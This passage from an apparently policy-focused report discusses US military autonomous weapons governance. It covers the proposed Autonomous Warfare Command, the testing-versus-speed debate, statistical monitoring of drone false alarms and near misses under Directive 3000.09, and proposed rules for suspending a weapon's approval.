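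Officials said that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects in GAO's survey included weapons for recognising targets and for defeating camouflage, both close to the drone's task. Empty posts and unfinished plans make it less likely that somebody independent would notice an unreliable weapon, though they do not prove that any particular weapon is unreliable.

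### Autonomous Warfare Command and the case for speed

The Pentagon's case for moving faster starts with how long weapons take to build. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) put the average expected time to a first usable capability at about 12 years for 79 major programmes, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Soldiers facing an enemy that changes its drones every few months may die waiting for a defence. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the autumn Hegseth issued a memo meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

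The largest change is organisational. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each branch of the armed forces will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

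The Pentagon is to propose a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command to the president by January 7, 2027, and the command is to start operating by October 1, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command requires legislation, but the memo allows Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the weapons. The mission statement does not address reliability, but Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command and requires commanders to use autonomous weapons only in the ways testers and reviewers have approved.

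The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that there is no evidence that military AI meets even basic safety engineering principles. It objects that developers and militaries with an interest in deployment set their own thresholds under commercial and military secrecy. It wants independent assessments of specific claims about specific uses, which is close to what a safety case provides, and a moratorium on military AI until such evidence exists. Its argument doesn't support a moratorium that broad, which would also stop a program that only compares old and new satellite images. Such a program might have revealed the school in Minab.

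It is also doubtful that testing explains the 12 years. GAO found that tests mostly expose plans that were unrealistic from the start, although programmes often blame delays on the problems that tests uncover. In November 2025 Hegseth nevertheless ordered the department to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements. Testing the drone with 3,000 sorties by a fleet of 100 takes about a month, less than 1% of 12 years. Skipping these sorties would save little time and remove the main evidence about the false-alarm rate.

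Speed matters more for updates, because a month of flights is a long time if the enemy repaints its vehicles every month. An army can partly meet both sides' demands by sending new drones to the front at once but requiring a person to approve each attack. The drones are useful from the first day, and their recordings provide the evidence about real wartime traffic that the safety case most lacks. The army loses whatever attacks its operators are too slow to approve. That loss is small over a road, but it could be unacceptable for a weapon that has seconds to stop a missile.

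### Near misses, changing traffic and updates

Approval depends on a forecast of how the system will perform, so somebody has to check whether the forecast comes true. Under UL 4600, developers should attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim it is attached to is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

Near misses are the most informative indicator because there are more of them. Suppose a drone's network raises one false alarm a day and a second sensor stops nine in ten of them. In ten days the drone has nine near misses and one wrongful attack, on average. If the traffic changes and the false-alarm rate triples, those averages rise to 27 and three. Three or more attacks would occur by chance about 8% of the time at the old rate, so they are weak evidence that the rate has changed. If errors are independent, 27 or more near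 misses would occur by chance about once in a million such periods. Near misses are weaker evidence if errors cluster, but still much stronger than the count of attacks.

Someone has to examine each blocked attack to find out whether the vehicle was really civilian. The army also needs to count the attacks it could not check. If it inspects the wreckage from 40 of 200 attacks and finds one wrongful attack, the best simple estimate is five among the 200. Even that estimate is optimistic if the army can reach only the wrecks on its own side of the front.

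A fall in the number of "military" labels can be a warning sign, because false alarms continue even when real targets become rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, if the number of labels falls from about ten per sortie to one, the share of attacks that are wrongful rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. Commanders may take the fall as good news because it suggests that the enemy has left. The monitoring team should also track weather, vehicle types and the share of objects that the network flags as unfamiliar, and compare them with the recordings from the test.

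Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a weapon's network on pictures of tanks with metal cages would require a new review. The network's design and targets might stay the same, but every weight could change.

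A clearer rule would treat any change to the weights as a new network, which must pass the full set of stored recordings before it flies armed. A change to the target list or the district would also need a new safety case, because it undermines claims that no recording can test. Small repairs would then take days instead of months, and nobody would have to argue about whether they were substantial.

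### Conditions for withdrawal

Directive 3000.09 requires that operators be able to shut down a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, but it sets no conditions for ending an approval. Leaving that decision until something goes wrong is dangerous, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed. After the first killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

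The FAA had the relevant number but no rule that forced it to act on it. By then airlines depended on the aircraft, and an army in the middle of a war would depend on its drones at least as much. The approval should therefore state in advance what ends it. For the drone, the conditions might be:

- A confirmed wrongful attack of a kind that the safety case did not foresee suspends every drone with the same network.
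- More than 20 near misses in ten days, where nine is normal, suspends the drones in that district. If errors are independent, this limit would detect a tripled false-alarm rate within ten days about nine times in ten, and would be crossed by chance about once in 2,300 periods.
- A fall in "military" labels below a set number per sortie suspends attacks until somebody has counted the targets again.
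- Missing records from more than a set share of flights suspend the approval, because nobody can then apply the other conditions.
- The approval expires after 90 days unless the reviewers renew it on new evidence.

During a suspension, the drones can keep flying, with a person again approving each attack. This makes a commander less reluctant to report poor performance and gives an enemy less to gain from using decoys to cause false alarms. The officer who can restore lethal authority should be someone other than the commander who wants it restored, and should have to record in writing which claim in the safety case failed and what evidence now supports it.
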